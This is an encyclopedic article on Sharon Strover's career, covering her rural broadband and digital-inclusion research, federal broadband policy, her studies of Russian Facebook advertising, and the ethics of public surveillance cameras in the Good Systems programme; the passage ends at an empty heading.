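# Sharon Strover: career, broadband research and work on the ethics of AI

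## Career and posts at the University of Texas at Austin

Sharon Strover is a communication scholar at the University of Texas at Austin who has worked on telecommunications policy since the 1980s and on artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2019. She is the Philip G. Warner Regents Professor in Communication, teaches in the School of Journalism and Media, and co-directs the Technology and Information Policy Institute (TIPI) in the university's Moody College of Communication. She also helped found Good Systems, the university's eight-year research programme on ethical AI, and chaired it in 2022–23.

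Strover's original field is telecommunications policy, the laws, subsidies and regulatory decisions that determine who may run communication networks, whom they must serve and on what terms. Since the late 1990s, much of Strover's work in this field has concerned broadband, which is fast, always-on internet service. The digital divide is the gap between people who have internet service and can use it and those who lack it or cannot use it. Digital inclusion is the effort to close that gap by giving everyone affordable service, a device and the skills to use them.

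AI entered this field largely through institutions that Strover already studied. Local governments that had dealt with cable franchises and broadband networks began to buy cameras with software that interprets the images, and disinformation spread over social media. Strover's later projects cover both subjects and AI training for city employees. In 2026 she published an essay on the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon. In a 2023 interview for Good Systems' *Positive Friction*, Strover explained the newer work by saying she had "always been interested in how we interact with media-related technologies".

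### Education and appointments

Strover took an honours degree in English at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, then a master's and a doctorate at Stanford University's Institute for Communication Research. *Sharon Strover*, a short biography from Carnegie Mellon University, names the same two universities. Strover's online *Vita*, the fullest record of the career that followed, stops at about 2012. It lists communication law among the master's subjects, and research methods and the social effects of telecommunications among the doctoral subjects. Strover used the training in methods in Texas, directing the university's Office of Survey Research from 1996 to 1998 and later surveying Texans about their use of computers, the internet and online government services.

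Strover joined the Department of Radio-Television-Film as an assistant professor in 1985, became an associate professor in 1991 and a full professor in 2001. Her early publications covered cable television, the effect of music video on radio, and the role of telephone networks in city growth. Two projects with the university's LBJ School of Public Affairs shaped much of her later work. The first, in 1988–89, dealt with telecommunications in cities, and the second, in 1989–90, with rural development. Each had a budget of about $60,000 and led to an edited book. Southwestern Bell and the Texas Telephone Association sponsored both, so an industry with a direct stake in telecommunications policy paid for some of her first research on it. For part of the 1990s, her conference papers dealt with the international trade in film and television, especially European co-productions and Latin American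 media. From 1999, she regularly studied rural internet service.

Strover was associate chair of the department in 2001–02, interim chair in 2002–03 and chair from 2003 to 2010. She received the Warner professorship in 2008.

In 2010 Strover worked in Washington for the Rural Utilities Service, the arm of the US Department of Agriculture that finances rural infrastructure. She worked on its Broadband Initiatives Program, which was then distributing federal stimulus money for rural networks. She went under an "IPA agreement" worth $93,000, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities. The department had just funded a five-year field experiment on rural broadband, with $223,000 going to Texas, so Strover also knew it as a grant-giver.

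Strover was a visiting professor at Arizona State University in 1989 and at Aarhus University in Denmark in 2005. Her University of Texas at Austin biography also lists stays at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Westminster, Stockholm and the New University of Lisbon.

Strover moved from Radio-Television-Film to the School of Journalism and Media after the period covered by the *Vita* and no later than September 2023, when Good Systems (2023) listed her in the school. *Sharon Strover*, an undated author biography from Tech Policy Press, describes her as "now" a professor there, while the IC2 Institute, another research unit of the university, lists both the school and the old department. A joint appointment, at least for a time, would explain the difference. In August 2025 the Technology and Information Policy Institute announced that the International Communication Association, the field's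 main international society, had made Strover a fellow.

### The Technology and Information Policy Institute

Strover's directorship of TIPI is the longest-lasting of these posts. The Technology and Information Policy Institute gives its founding date as May 1996 in *Welcome to TIPI*, and Strover became director the following year. The institute's name has changed at least once since, and probably twice. The "Texas Telecommunications Policy Institute", apparently the same body, published a policy brief on children and the internet in August 1997. By September 1999 the institute's reports carried the name Telecommunications and Information Policy Institute. "Technology" had replaced "Telecommunications" by 2018, although Strover's entry in the University of Texas at Austin's directory of experts, *Sharon Strover*, still has the older form.

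Public agencies commissioned much of the early work. In 1998 Strover and a colleague, Lon Berquist, reported to the Texas Health and Human Services Commission on the feasibility of 211, a three-digit telephone number that connects callers to social services. TIPI later studied online government for the state's Department of Information Resources and evaluated community networks, local projects that gave residents internet access and training. Strover also presented the findings to a Texas legislative subcommittee in 2000 and to congressional staff in 2002. Today the institute publishes policy briefs and research papers, hosts outside speakers and gives research fellowships to graduate students.

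TIPI has an endowment from what it calls the Moody grant and otherwise relies on grants and gifts. The largest sums in Strover's list of grants came from the government of Portugal, which committed about $3 million for 2007–12 and about $2 million for 2012–17 to joint research and teaching in digital media with Portuguese universities. Each broadband grant in the list was much smaller. The Telecommunications Infrastructure Fund Board, a Texas state body, gave $338,000 in 2002–03 to assess community networks, and the federal Appalachian Regional Commission gave just under $100,000 in 2000 for a study of telecommunications in its region.

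The list also includes companies, mostly with smaller amounts: $25,000 from Samsung in 1997, $50,000 from the GTE Foundation and $42,000 from Microsoft in 2000, and $10,000 from AT&T in 2004. The University of Texas at Austin also names Facebook and Google among the funders of Strover's research but gives no amounts or dates. A list of grants can hardly show whether a sponsor shaped a result. But some of these firms sell the services or run the platforms that Strover's research examines, so readers of the individual studies have reason to check who funded each one.

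Strover ran the institute alone until 2020. Keri Stephens, a professor of communication studies at the university, became co-director that year, according to Stephens's curriculum vitae (2026). Some biographies still list Strover as sole director, probably because nobody has updated them. Stephens studies disasters, crisis communication and the use of mobile devices at work, and the institute's work now reflects both directors' interests. In late 2024 the Technology and Information Policy Institute listed three areas of focus: digital equity, AI, and "disasters, risk and resiliency".

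### Good Systems

Good Systems launched in September 2019 as one of three "grand challenges", the university's name for large research programmes that cross departments. Kenneth Fleischmann, a professor in the School of Information, was its first chair. In *Designing AI Technologies that Benefit Society*, Fleischmann (2019) defined good systems as "human-AI partnerships that address society's needs and values". The definition deliberately departed from engineering usage, where the best solution is usually the most accurate or efficient one. A system can be accurate and efficient and still do harm, which Fleischmann compared to an operation that succeeds although the patient dies.

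The plan had two four-year phases. In the first, researchers would work out how to define, evaluate and build such systems. In the second, they would put them into use, with attention to regulation and industry partnerships. Researchers from about two dozen departments and units had joined by the launch.

The programme began with seed projects funded for one year each, then concentrated on six core projects, which it announced in October 2021 (Good Systems 2021). These were to last six years each, until about the end of the programme's eight-year term. They cover robots, smart hand tools, smart cities, disinformation, racial injustice and intrusive surveillance. Strover leads the surveillance project, Being Watched, which studies the ethics of cameras in public places and the AI that analyses their images.

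Core projects have fairly small budgets. Stephens, who co-leads the robot project, puts its budget at $750,000 and its team at 20 scholars. If that sum covers all six years, it comes to $125,000 a year, or $6,250 per scholar. The organisers never intended the university to be the only funder. Samuel Baker, who became chair in 2021, expected the core projects, like the seed projects before them, to lead to broader research funded by outside grants and foundations.

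The chair leads an executive team of faculty members, and a new chair has usually taken over each academic year. Junfeng Jiao, a scholar of city planning, held the post in 2020–21, and Baker, who teaches English literature, held it in 2021–22. Strover was chair in 2022–23, and Sherri Greenberg of the LBJ School succeeded her. Good Systems (2024) announced Luis Sentis, from the engineering school, as chair for 2024–25, and by August 2026 Fleischmann was chair again.

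Good Systems, on its page *Sharon Strover*, lists Strover as a founding member, a past chair and the leader of Being Watched. Many people have taken turns leading the programme. Strover led it for one year, stayed on the executive team afterwards, and has led one of its six core projects.

OpenAI released ChatGPT that year. In the outgoing chair's letter, which Good Systems published in September 2023, Strover admitted that the group had discussed large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, only "sporadically" over the previous couple of years. The public reaction changed the group's public profile more than its research plan. Its core projects were already under way on other kinds of AI, but they now had a much larger audience, and requests to speak became routine. Members of the group helped to plan or teach a new online master's degree in AI and an AI essentials course open to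 all students, faculty and staff.

Strover also wrote in the letter that the executive team spent its monthly meetings for the first six months hearing members describe their own research. For many of them, she wrote, this was the first direct picture of what the other projects were doing. Good Systems was meant to bring disciplines together, but as the programme entered its fourth year, its project leaders had seen little of one another's work. By the end of the term, they had agreed to look for themes that linked the projects.

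Good Systems' closest partner outside the university that year was the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, a British research effort on AI. The partnership led to a workshop of several days near Washington in December 2022, where senior researchers from both countries criticised the research proposals of junior faculty and postdoctoral researchers. The Hub later held a conference in Edinburgh, where Strover gave a keynote address, "Charting a Path toward Ethical AI". MITRE, a non-profit corporation that runs research centres for US government agencies, donated $1 million to Good Systems, and in the spring of 2023 the two worked on new proposals and on ways to connect their research. Good Systems researchers also won more than $3 million from the US National Science Foundation to study robots in social settings. Strover wrote the letter as the departing head of the programme, and it mostly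 lists activities, with little about what the research had found.

Good Systems is now close to the end of its eight years. In Good Systems' August 2026 interview *We Chose the Right Problem*, Fleischmann called the work so far "Good Systems 1.0" and said the team was planning a second version but had not settled its form. Fleischmann was proudest of the network of partners, above all the City of Austin, which still collaborates on most of the core projects. Several members had sat on the city's AI advisory council, and several had testified at hearings on the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which the governor signed in 2025. Fleischmann did not say what, if anything, the testimony changed in the law.

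In September 2026, the University of Texas at Austin announced a $30 million National Science Foundation centre on how people and robots adapt to one another. The centre, which brings together six universities, grew out of the robot project that Baker and Stephens help to lead, and is the clearest sign that the core projects could attract larger sums.

The chair appears to have changed again in the same month, with Chandra Bhat succeeding Fleischmann for what should be the last year of the original plan. On 1 September Good Systems ran the headline "Changing of the Chairs" beside portraits of Fleischmann, on the left, and Bhat, on the right. The 2021 announcement had shown the outgoing chair on the left and the successor on the right.

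## Rural broadband and digital inclusion

Strover had studied rural internet service for two decades before Good Systems began. Much of that research depends on distinguishing whether people can buy broadband, whether they do, and whether they can then use it well.

In an invented town of 1,000 homes, the network reaches 950, so availability, the share of households that could buy service at their address, is 95%. Only 600 households subscribe, so adoption is 60%. In perhaps 400 homes, someone can find a job advertisement online and submit an application, so effective use is 40% on that one test. The figure would be different for banking or a video call with a doctor.

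A construction subsidy can bring the network to the last 50 homes, but it does little for the 350 households that could already subscribe and do not, unless a new company arrives and prices fall. A discount on the monthly bill would bring in some of them. Training mainly improves effective use, though people who learn what the internet is good for may also decide to subscribe. *Broadband internet can help rural communities connect if they use it*, written by researchers for The Conversation, describes new users' need for a "support system" of friends, relatives, a helpful librarian or a class. A family that borrows a library hotspot, a device that connects a home to the internet over a mobile phone network, gets online for a week but does not count as a subscriber in these statistics.

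### The case against relying on the market

A company that lays cable needs enough customers along the route to repay the cost, and rural areas have fewer customers, farther apart. Strover raised this problem with three economists and a geographer in a discussion later published by the Center for Rural Strategies, an advocacy group. Strover (2011) argued in *Scholars' Roundtable* that rural regions have had little competition among providers, and that some data suggest customers pay more as a result. Public investment might attract rivals and lower prices.

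Kenneth Flamm, one of the economists, cautioned that where a single company provides the service, a subsidy may simply add to its profits. He had also found in his studies that rural households were less likely to subscribe than similar urban and suburban ones, even after allowing for differences in price, so cheaper service alone might not close the gap.

Another participant, Shane Greenstein of Northwestern University, doubted that new networks would change rural economies much. Businesses that depend on information technology avoid places with poor connections, so when a network arrives late, most local firms have little need for it. Strover largely agreed. She wrote that regions without broadband would be "crippled", but that having it was only "treading water or keeping up". On this view, a subsidy can succeed in a county that shows no growth, because the county would otherwise have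 declined. That is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can observe a decline that the network prevented. Strover also wanted to count what she called "soft outcomes", such as a Texas sheepherder learning online how to look after the herd better.

Strover returned to the national debate in 2014 with the essay *The U.S. Digital Divide: A Call for a New Philosophy*, which she later cited for the point that rural regions have historically had fewer ways to get online. Her commentaries from the following years, summarised by the Benton Institute, suggest what that philosophy might be. In them she called broadband "essential infrastructure" and asked whether rural Americans deserve the speeds that cities have. A phone company would ask whether rural customers can repay the cost of the cable, but someone who starts from Strover's question can accept a network that loses money, much as a county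 accepts that a road earns none. Her principle does not settle the harder question of how much to spend on the last homes, which are the most expensive to connect.

### A field study of federal grants

The Department of Agriculture's Community Connect programme gives grants for broadband networks in rural communities. In *The impact of rural broadband development*, LaRose, Strover and colleagues (2011) used the programme as a natural experiment, since they did not choose which communities received grants. They surveyed residents of four communities in 2005 and 2008.

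Broadband adoption rose where the grants had paid for networks, but also in a place where the government had awarded a grant and then terminated it. Broadband was spreading across the country then, so some of the increase would have come without federal money, and four communities are too few to say how much. The researchers found no effect on residents' economic activities or on their satisfaction with the community. Three years may be too short for either to change, but the result gave little support to the promises usually made for such grants.

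One of the communities took part in ConnectKentucky, a state initiative that included public education about broadband. The education increased adoption somewhat by improving residents' opinion of the service. This was early evidence that persuasion can raise adoption independently of network construction.

Community Connect still pays for broadband networks. In a later study of 23 projects approved in 2017–19, John Pender found that upload speeds in the project areas rose by about 28% on average, while download speeds did not change.

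### Adoption and rural growth

Strover's best-known broadband findings come from work with two rural development specialists, Brian Whitacre of Oklahoma State University and Roberto Gallardo, then at Mississippi State University. Until about 2011, researchers had little reliable data on where networks ran. The federal stimulus then paid for a National Broadband Map. In *Rural Broadband Availability and Adoption*, the three combined the map with a household survey and county subscription figures that providers had filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

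Household broadband adoption was 13 percentage points lower outside metropolitan areas than inside them in both 2003 and 2010, and the gap had widened among poor, elderly and less educated households. The three researchers estimated how much of the gap came from differences in people and how much from differences in networks, and found that network availability accounted for a large part. According to *At the Edges of the National Digital Platform* (Strover, Whitacre and colleagues, 2017), a later paper by the same three attributed about half of the rural–urban gap to lower incomes and education. Neither result supports the idea that the gap exists simply because rural people do not want broadband.

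Competition also mattered. Households in counties with fewer than three providers were less likely to subscribe, and non-metropolitan counties that gained providers between 2008 and 2010 also gained subscribers. Connected Nation, a programme related to ConnectKentucky, was an exception. In the two states the researchers examined, participating counties gained many more providers than similar counties elsewhere, but did not gain more subscribers than those counties. This is hard to reconcile with the Kentucky result, and shows that a programme meant to promote adoption may not do so.

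The team then used three methods to test whether broadband made rural counties richer. The simplest compared counties in a single year, 2010. Those with low adoption, few providers or poor availability had lower incomes, more poverty and fewer firms. This comparison does not show whether poor broadband holds a county back or broadband companies avoid poor counties.

The second method subtracted each county's earlier figures from its later ones, which removed whatever had stayed the same, such as the county's distance from a city. Whitacre, Gallardo and Strover (2014) did this for 2008 and 2011 in *Does rural broadband impact jobs and income?*. In counties where broadband adoption had risen, median household income and the share of people running their own non-farm business had also risen. A rise in availability alone had no statistically detectable effect on jobs or income.

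For the third, the researchers used figures from 2001, when rural broadband hardly existed, to predict which counties would later have high adoption. They matched counties with similar predictions, then compared those that reached high adoption by 2010 with those that did not. According to Oklahoma State University's *Rural economies found to benefit from broadband* (2014), counties where at least 60% of households had a wired connection saw faster income growth and a smaller rise in unemployment. Counties below 40% saw slower growth in the number of businesses and employees. Broadband availability again mattered far less than adoption.

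Whitacre concluded that governments should spend more on getting people to use broadband and less on subsidising providers alone. In the invented town, that means focusing less on the 50 homes without a line and more on the 350 that have one but do not subscribe.

### Cause or correlation

The matching does not prove that adoption caused the growth, and the team did not say it did. Whitacre noted that the model would miss, for example, a county's unusual success in attracting an outside firm. Strover sounded more certain when presenting the work. Telecompetitor's *Higher Rural Broadband Adoption Linked with Economic Health* quotes her as saying that adoption "does have an impact on household income and employment". Timing is another problem, because the researchers measured adoption in 2010, at the end of the decade over which they measured growth. A county that prospered after 2001 would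 have had more households able to afford a subscription by 2010, even if broadband had done nothing for its economy.

The effect of broadband networks is also hard to isolate. In *Broadband Internet and New Firm Location Decisions in Rural Areas*, Kim and Orazem (2016) studied Iowa and North Carolina and found that rural ZIP codes with broadband in 1999 had already attracted more new firms in 1990–92, before it was available (correlation 0.49). After subtracting this earlier advantage, they still found that new firms were 55% to 98% more likely to choose a ZIP code with broadband. A stricter test reduced the figure to 5%, which they regarded as a lower bound.

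Kim and Orazem found a positive effect of availability, whereas Whitacre and colleagues had found almost none. Both results can be right. Kim and Orazem looked only at new firms, which can choose a location with broadband in mind, while county totals consist mostly of older firms that chose their locations before broadband existed. Also, a firm that chooses one town over a neighboring one adds nothing to the region, so availability can matter a good deal to a town even if it matters very little to rural America as a whole.

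A study of discounted broadband provides better evidence that adoption itself helps people find work. Comcast, a cable company, offered cheaper broadband to qualifying low-income families. Zuo's *Employment Effects of Subsidized Broadband Internet for Low-Income Americans* compared eligible and ineligible people, in places Comcast did and did not serve, before and after the offer began. Employment and earnings rose among eligible people where the offer was available. This is much closer to a causal test than the county comparisons, although Zuo studied low-income people in general rather than rural counties.

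In *Broadband adoption and availability*, University of Missouri researchers studied both measures in rural counties in April and May 2020, using a statistical method designed to remove the influence of employment on broadband. Availability and wired adoption each raised the employment rate, and adoption had the larger effect, according to Telecompetitor's *Wired Broadband Boosts Rural Employment*. The 2014 papers also found that adoption mattered more, but their results on availability differed. The effects may have been unusually large because these were the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when some people needed a home connection to keep working.

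More recent research has turned to subsidised construction. In *Impacts of the USDA Broadband Initiatives Program on Employment and Telework*, Rupasingha, Pender and Dinterman (2025) used confidential census records to estimate how employment and telework changed in places funded by the stimulus programme that Strover helped to run in 2010. Individual records are a clear improvement on county averages, though all three researchers work for the department that ran the programme.

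Job gains from such a programme would be compatible with the 2014 papers. A new line to an unserved home raises availability, but it also lets the household subscribe for the first time, so the benefit may come through adoption. Whitacre and colleagues had tested whether extra availability alone was enough, over three years and across counties where many people already had service. Job gains would contradict the cruder claim, which some readers might take from those papers, that construction money is wasted.

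The Connect America Fund, a $10 billion federal programme, paid companies to serve rural areas that they would otherwise have neglected. Munyikwa, in *The Last Mile of Broadband*, followed counties from 2013 to 2019 and found that the money raised weekly wages. But Manda, Srinivasavaradhan and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficacy of the Connect America Fund*, checked 537,000 addresses in 15 states on the companies' websites and concluded that the programme had largely failed. According to the Internet Society's *Measuring Broadband Policy Success in Rural America*, more than 40% of the funded addresses appeared to have no service from the company paid to serve them. If that is right, the wage gains must have come from the remaining addresses, from the construction work, or from differences between counties that the model did not account for.

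### Hotspot lending in Kansas and Maine

Strover's next large project concerned people whom neither the market nor these subsidies had served. The New York Public Library had lent 10,000 hotspots to people without home broadband, and Strover had worked with the borrowers. The library then passed foundation money to the state libraries of Kansas and Maine so that they could try lending hotspots in small towns. Strover's team at the University of Texas at Austin proposed to study the results in a project called *At the Edges of the National Digital Platform*. The team asked the Institute of Museum and Library Services, a federal agency, for $496,000, and the agency funded the project.

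The team began visiting the 24 participating libraries in the summer of 2016. Kansas had 95 devices in 18 libraries, in towns of 546 to about 16,000 people. Maine had 80 in six libraries in Washington County, which borders Canada and had the state's highest unemployment. According to The Society Pages, the researchers interviewed more than 100 people, including librarians, school and local officials, and borrowers.

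Most borrowers had no home connection, overwhelmingly because of cost. Several had given up a wired service because it cost $50 to $80 a month. In Washington County, librarians saw demand rise in winter, when heating bills left families with less to spend on the internet. Many borrowers had a mobile phone plan, but the data ran out before they could do much. Seasonal migrant workers could also borrow a device if they had a local address.

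Borrowers most valued keeping in touch with family and friends. They also did homework, looked for jobs, banked, shopped and watched films. Privacy mattered because people preferred not to deal with health or financial matters at a library computer. Home-schooling families downloaded lesson plans, and one parent said home-schooling would be impossible without the device. In an article for the library agency, Strover wrote that less expected borrowers included volunteers who took card payments at a county fair and a hunting group that registered members at its convention.

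The hotspots worked where the phone signal was good. Some Kansas libraries had to return theirs because they could not get a signal. In Maine, two libraries lost a signal that had worked a few months earlier, possibly because the phone company had moved its antennas. Official maps were little help, since they tended to show more providers and faster speeds than the team found. Strover's papers with Whitacre and Gallardo had relied on the same federal map to measure availability, so if it was wrong in many places, their estimates of availability's effects could be too small.

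Data limits also caused trouble. The Maine devices shut down after 2.5 gigabytes in a month, roughly an hour of high-definition video. Kansas began with a six-gigabyte limit, which the state library negotiated away after complaints. No Kansas library had more than eight devices, and most lent them for a week at a time. In Coffeyville, almost 50 people were on the waiting list, and a borrower who returned a hotspot might wait a month to borrow one again.

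The team also studied how lending programmes were run and found that management made a difference. The Kansas state library held monthly online meetings and moved hotspots from places with no signal to places with one. Maine had nobody doing this routinely, and some hotspots ended up in a box under a librarian's desk. When the Kansas trial ended after a year, 11 of the 18 libraries found the money to continue. Elsewhere, local authorities sometimes refused to pay even when the librarians wanted to continue, and theft effectively closed one Kansas programme.

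Interviews of this kind show what people did with the hotspots and why they wanted them. To find out whether the hotspots improved children's marks or helped applicants get jobs, researchers would have to compare borrowers with similar families who had no device. Lending depended on special funding and private phone companies, and Strover elsewhere called it "useful, if temporary".

### Federal support since 2024

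In July 2024, the FCC extended E-Rate, the federal programme that discounts internet service for schools and libraries, to hotspots that people take home. This gave libraries the prospect of steadier money, but the FCC, now under a Republican majority, reversed the decision on 30 September 2025. In the FCC's *Addressing the Homework Gap through the E-Rate Program* (2025), the majority held that the Communications Act does not allow E-Rate to pay for internet use away from the school or library. In a summary, the FCC (2025) also said that the earlier rules were poor stewardship of scarce funds and invited waste and fraud, and that it had ordered the denial of pending requests for 2025. The vote followed party lines, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Stops E-Rate Funding for Off-Campus Wi-Fi* (2025).

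The American Library Association disputes that reading of the law in its *Frequently Asked Questions on the FCC's Recent Reversal*. The legal question is where Congress meant the money to be used. Strover's fieldwork addresses a separate question, whether home use serves a library's purpose, and the evidence from Kansas and Maine supports the librarians' view that it does. Libraries may still lend hotspots, but they must pay for them from other sources, as the 11 Kansas libraries did.

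In June 2026, the FCC asked in *Ensuring Children's Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services* (2026) whether it should narrow E-Rate now that most schools and libraries are connected. The public had until 13 October to comment. The programme provides about $3 billion a year to more than 100,000 schools and 11,000 libraries, according to *Schools, libraries sound alarm over potential changes to federal internet program* (Sequeira, 2026). The FCC's reasoning concerns connections to these buildings, not to homes. In the towns that Strover visited, people parked outside the library at night to use its wifi because they had none at home.

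Support for adoption has fallen the most. The Affordable Connectivity Program, which discounted the monthly broadband bills of low-income households, ended in May 2024. Horrigan (2025), in *The ACP Boosted Rural Adoption and Helped Keep the Subscription Vulnerable Online*, argued that it had increased rural subscriptions. *A Preliminary Evaluation of the ACP Program* supports the general point, finding that eligible people were more likely to have home broadband than comparable ineligible people. Eligible women, though not men, were also more likely to be employed, apparently because more of them could work remotely.

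Funding to build networks has survived. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program has $42.5 billion to bring service to every location, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts (2025). In June 2025 the administration rewrote the program's rules. The Quello Center (2025), a research centre at Michigan State University, pointed out that this removed the digital equity parts and put spending on anything but networks in doubt. Georgetown Law's *Universal Broadband Summit Report* (2026) concluded, as Whitacre, Gallardo and Strover had more than a decade earlier, that money for networks will not by itself get households online.

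Congress had set aside $2.75 billion for the Digital Equity Act to teach digital skills and help people adopt broadband. The administration cancelled the grants in May 2025. In July 2026 a federal judge, John D. Bates, ruled that the president could not end the programme alone and that the government could not use race as a factor in awarding the money, as The Express reported in *Rural communities in Pa. and elsewhere wait after mixed ruling* (2026). The government can restore the programme without the provision on race, according to the Altoona Mirror's *More broadband funding slated to flow into state* (2026). In September, Tribble reported in *Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars* (2026) that rural communities were still waiting for the money and that digital-skills programmes for ethnic and racial minorities had stopped.

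## Research on disinformation, public cameras and AI in city government

Strover came to AI through research on political propaganda. When Good Systems launched in 2019, one of her graduate students, Jaewon Choi, told The Daily Texan that he had spent about a year on a project about Russian political advertising on Facebook. The team's published work draws on studies of propaganda and persuasion, a branch of communication research much older than the study of broadband. Strover's broadband research seems to have played no direct part in the project.

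AI mattered to the project because software helped to produce political messages and decide who saw them. Good Systems' project page, *Disinformation in Context*, defines a good system as social, organisational and political as well as technological.

### Russian advertisements on Facebook

In May 2018, congressional committees released 3,519 Facebook advertisements bought by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran covert influence campaigns. The intelligence agencies estimated that more than 11.4 million Americans had seen them. In *Good News, Bad News*, Alvarez, Choi and Strover (2020) studied the emotion in the advertisements' text. After discarding those with faulty records, they used software to score the wording of the remaining 3,425 from very negative to very positive. The software flagged probable sarcasm separately.

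Of the advertisements, 1,474 were positive, 789 negative, 725 neutral and 437 sarcastic. Positive advertisements drew more views and clicks. The wording was especially negative in September 2016 and became more positive after the November election.

The researchers suggested that friendly messages drew people into groups built around an identity, such as the fake group Black Matters, so that later attacks on that identity would cause more anger. If so, labelling false claims would do little good, since an advertisement that praises a group may contain nothing false. They wanted platforms to hold political advertising to separate standards that considered its emotional content as well as its source.

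The explanation is much less certain than the counts. The software analyzed the accompanying text but not the words or images in the picture, so it could rate a proud caption beside a photograph of police violence as positive. Facebook gave better placement to ads it expected people to respond to, which may have produced some of the difference in views. The researchers called their conclusions about Russian intentions "somewhat speculative".

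In a follow-up study, *Mind games*, Park, Strover and colleagues (2022) added 2,025,211 tweets and found that the average message was slightly positive on Facebook and slightly negative on Twitter. Messages about African Americans were negative on both platforms, and most came from accounts posing as left-leaning. The team suggested that such messages might discourage left-leaning people from taking part in politics.

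The two studies disagree about when the wording on Facebook became more positive. Park and colleagues put the change about five months before the election, while the earlier paper put it just afterwards. Both used the same 3,425 advertisements, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers averaged the scores or read the trend. The disagreement weakens the argument for a deliberate schedule, because that argument relied largely on timing. Neither study measured whether the messages changed anyone's opinions or vote.

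### Privacy that depends on context

Strover's next AI project, which became Being Watched, was about the cameras that cities install in public places. Its approach to privacy comes from contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy in Context* (2009). Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting where the information arose. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared.

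Suppose a traffic camera records a woman crossing a junction, and city engineers use the clip to time the signals. Houston uses cameras and Bluetooth sensors in a similar way, according to GAO's *Smart Cities* (2025), a federal review. The engineers need to count cars and pedestrians but don't need to know who the woman is. Most people would expect this use of a traffic camera.

A detective then obtains the clip, so the same images have a new recipient, who wants to identify someone. That may be acceptable if a driver has just hit a pedestrian and the police need one clip from one junction, but it is much harder to defend if they can search every camera for anyone they like.

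Finally, somebody files an open records request, a legal demand for government documents, and the city releases the clip. The person asking could be a journalist checking how the police use traffic cameras or the woman's violent former husband, and neither has to keep the clip confidential.

Contextual integrity explains why the woman might accept the engineers' use and object to the others, even though she was on a public street throughout. Anyone who thinks that privacy ends at the front door will see no problem at any stage. Contextual integrity is less helpful when people disagree about the norms or have not yet formed any, as often happens with new technology.

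San Diego installed "smart" streetlights to save energy and improve traffic. The streetlights then became a police surveillance tool without the knowledge of the city council or the public, according to *Public policy meets public surveillance* (Strover, Cao and colleagues, 2021).

### Four analyses for cities

In the presentation *Being Watched*, Strover (2024) recommended four analyses to help cities think through such uses before they arise. The same clip shows how each would work.

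A functional analysis lists what the city uses its cameras for and what data each use produces. Here the listed use is signal timing, which produces video and traffic counts. Police investigation is not on the list, so officials would have to decide whether to add it, preferably before the police request the data.

A stakeholder analysis identifies who has an interest in the cameras, what they want and how much power they have. The engineers want accurate counts, the police want evidence and the supplier wants to keep its contract. The people on the street probably have the least influence, and their interests differ, since an undocumented immigrant has more to fear from the footage than most commuters do.

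Risk mitigation deals with harm to civil rights and the public's need to see government records, and these concerns can conflict. Releasing the clip could endanger the woman, but withholding it could prevent the journalist from checking on the police. A copy with her face blurred might satisfy both.

A data lifecycle analysis follows a video clip from recording through use, sharing and storage to deletion. If engineers keep only the counts and delete the video immediately, the police and the public have no footage to request. Portland did not save raw video from its sensors, while San Diego kept footage for up to five days. Early deletion also destroys evidence that could identify a dangerous driver or expose police misconduct.

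A city can learn from these analyses what to find out, but not how to weigh the woman's safety against the journalist's request, so someone still has to make that decision and be accountable for it.

### What the camera research found

The team compared US cities, surveyed experts, held focus groups in Austin and studied one city department. It also ran workshops, in Portugal and online, where participants responded to a fictional surveillance case based on real events.

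The 2021 comparison covered Chicago, Denver, Detroit, Portland, San Diego, San Francisco and Seattle. Later versions left out Denver. Strover and colleagues found that where the police led a camera project, policing took priority over transport, the environment and community support. Most of the projects had no explicit policy on the data. Seattle was an exception, with written rules on collecting, using, storing, deleting and sharing traffic camera footage. It was also the only city whose surveillance ordinance set out formal steps for consulting the public.

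Private involvement made responsibility harder to trace. In Detroit, businesses volunteered to join a camera scheme. In San Francisco, neighbourhood groups ran a privately funded network, and a lawsuit alleged that the police had violated the city's surveillance ordinance by using private footage of Black Lives Matter protests. The researchers chose cities with varied approaches, so their comparison doesn't show how common such cases are across the country.

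The team used the Delphi method for the expert survey, questioning a panel in repeated rounds so that its members could reconsider their answers. UT Austin's *Smart cities and ethical policies* (2022), a research poster, lists leading answers that appear to come from this survey. The experts wanted local laws on cameras to deal above all with data, transparency and privacy. They named safety as a main benefit, and misuse and police access among the main risks. They also wanted staff to be trained and to keep an activity log. The poster does not give the panel's size, so it is unclear how widely the experts shared these views.

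The six focus groups included 35 people in Austin and took place over about 18 months. A later poster from UT Austin lists the participants as six undergraduates, six people from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, seven activists and engaged citizens, four technology executives, five technology workers and seven older adults. At the Austin Public Library, the team spoke to 13 people: three in security, two in IT, seven front-desk and library staff, and one in innovation. They also toured the building to see its smart cameras.

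Participants wanted to know where footage went and who controlled it. Many were unsure what counted as public space now that doorbell cameras film the street and neighbours film shared hallways. Some worried that cities were using cameras to avoid dealing with more complex problems. Their own circumstances, such as immigration status, also affected how they saw the risks. Younger people tended to assume they had no privacy anyway and wanted the technology used for good purposes.

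Groups this small can uncover concerns that a questionnaire might miss, such as the one about apartment hallways, but they cannot show what share of Austin's residents holds a given view. At least 15 of the 35 participants worked in technology or came from a digital rights group, and they had probably thought about surveillance more than most people. Good Systems' *Behind the Lens* (2024) reports that older people are warier of surveillance than younger ones. That is plausible, but a sample of six undergraduates and seven older adults is too small to establish it. The library interviews are also limited because they cover only one institution in one city.

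The same article describes how Anita Varma, a media ethics scholar on the team, studied public debate about traffic cameras in California. Cities often put cameras where many people die in traffic, and those places tend to overlap with Black and Brown neighbourhoods. Residents agreed that the streets should be safer but questioned whether cameras addressed underlying problems such as badly designed roads. Varma argues that officials should answer specifically to the people a system harms most. A citywide opinion poll could easily miss them, so there is good reason to hold focus groups as well.

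### Controlling access to footage

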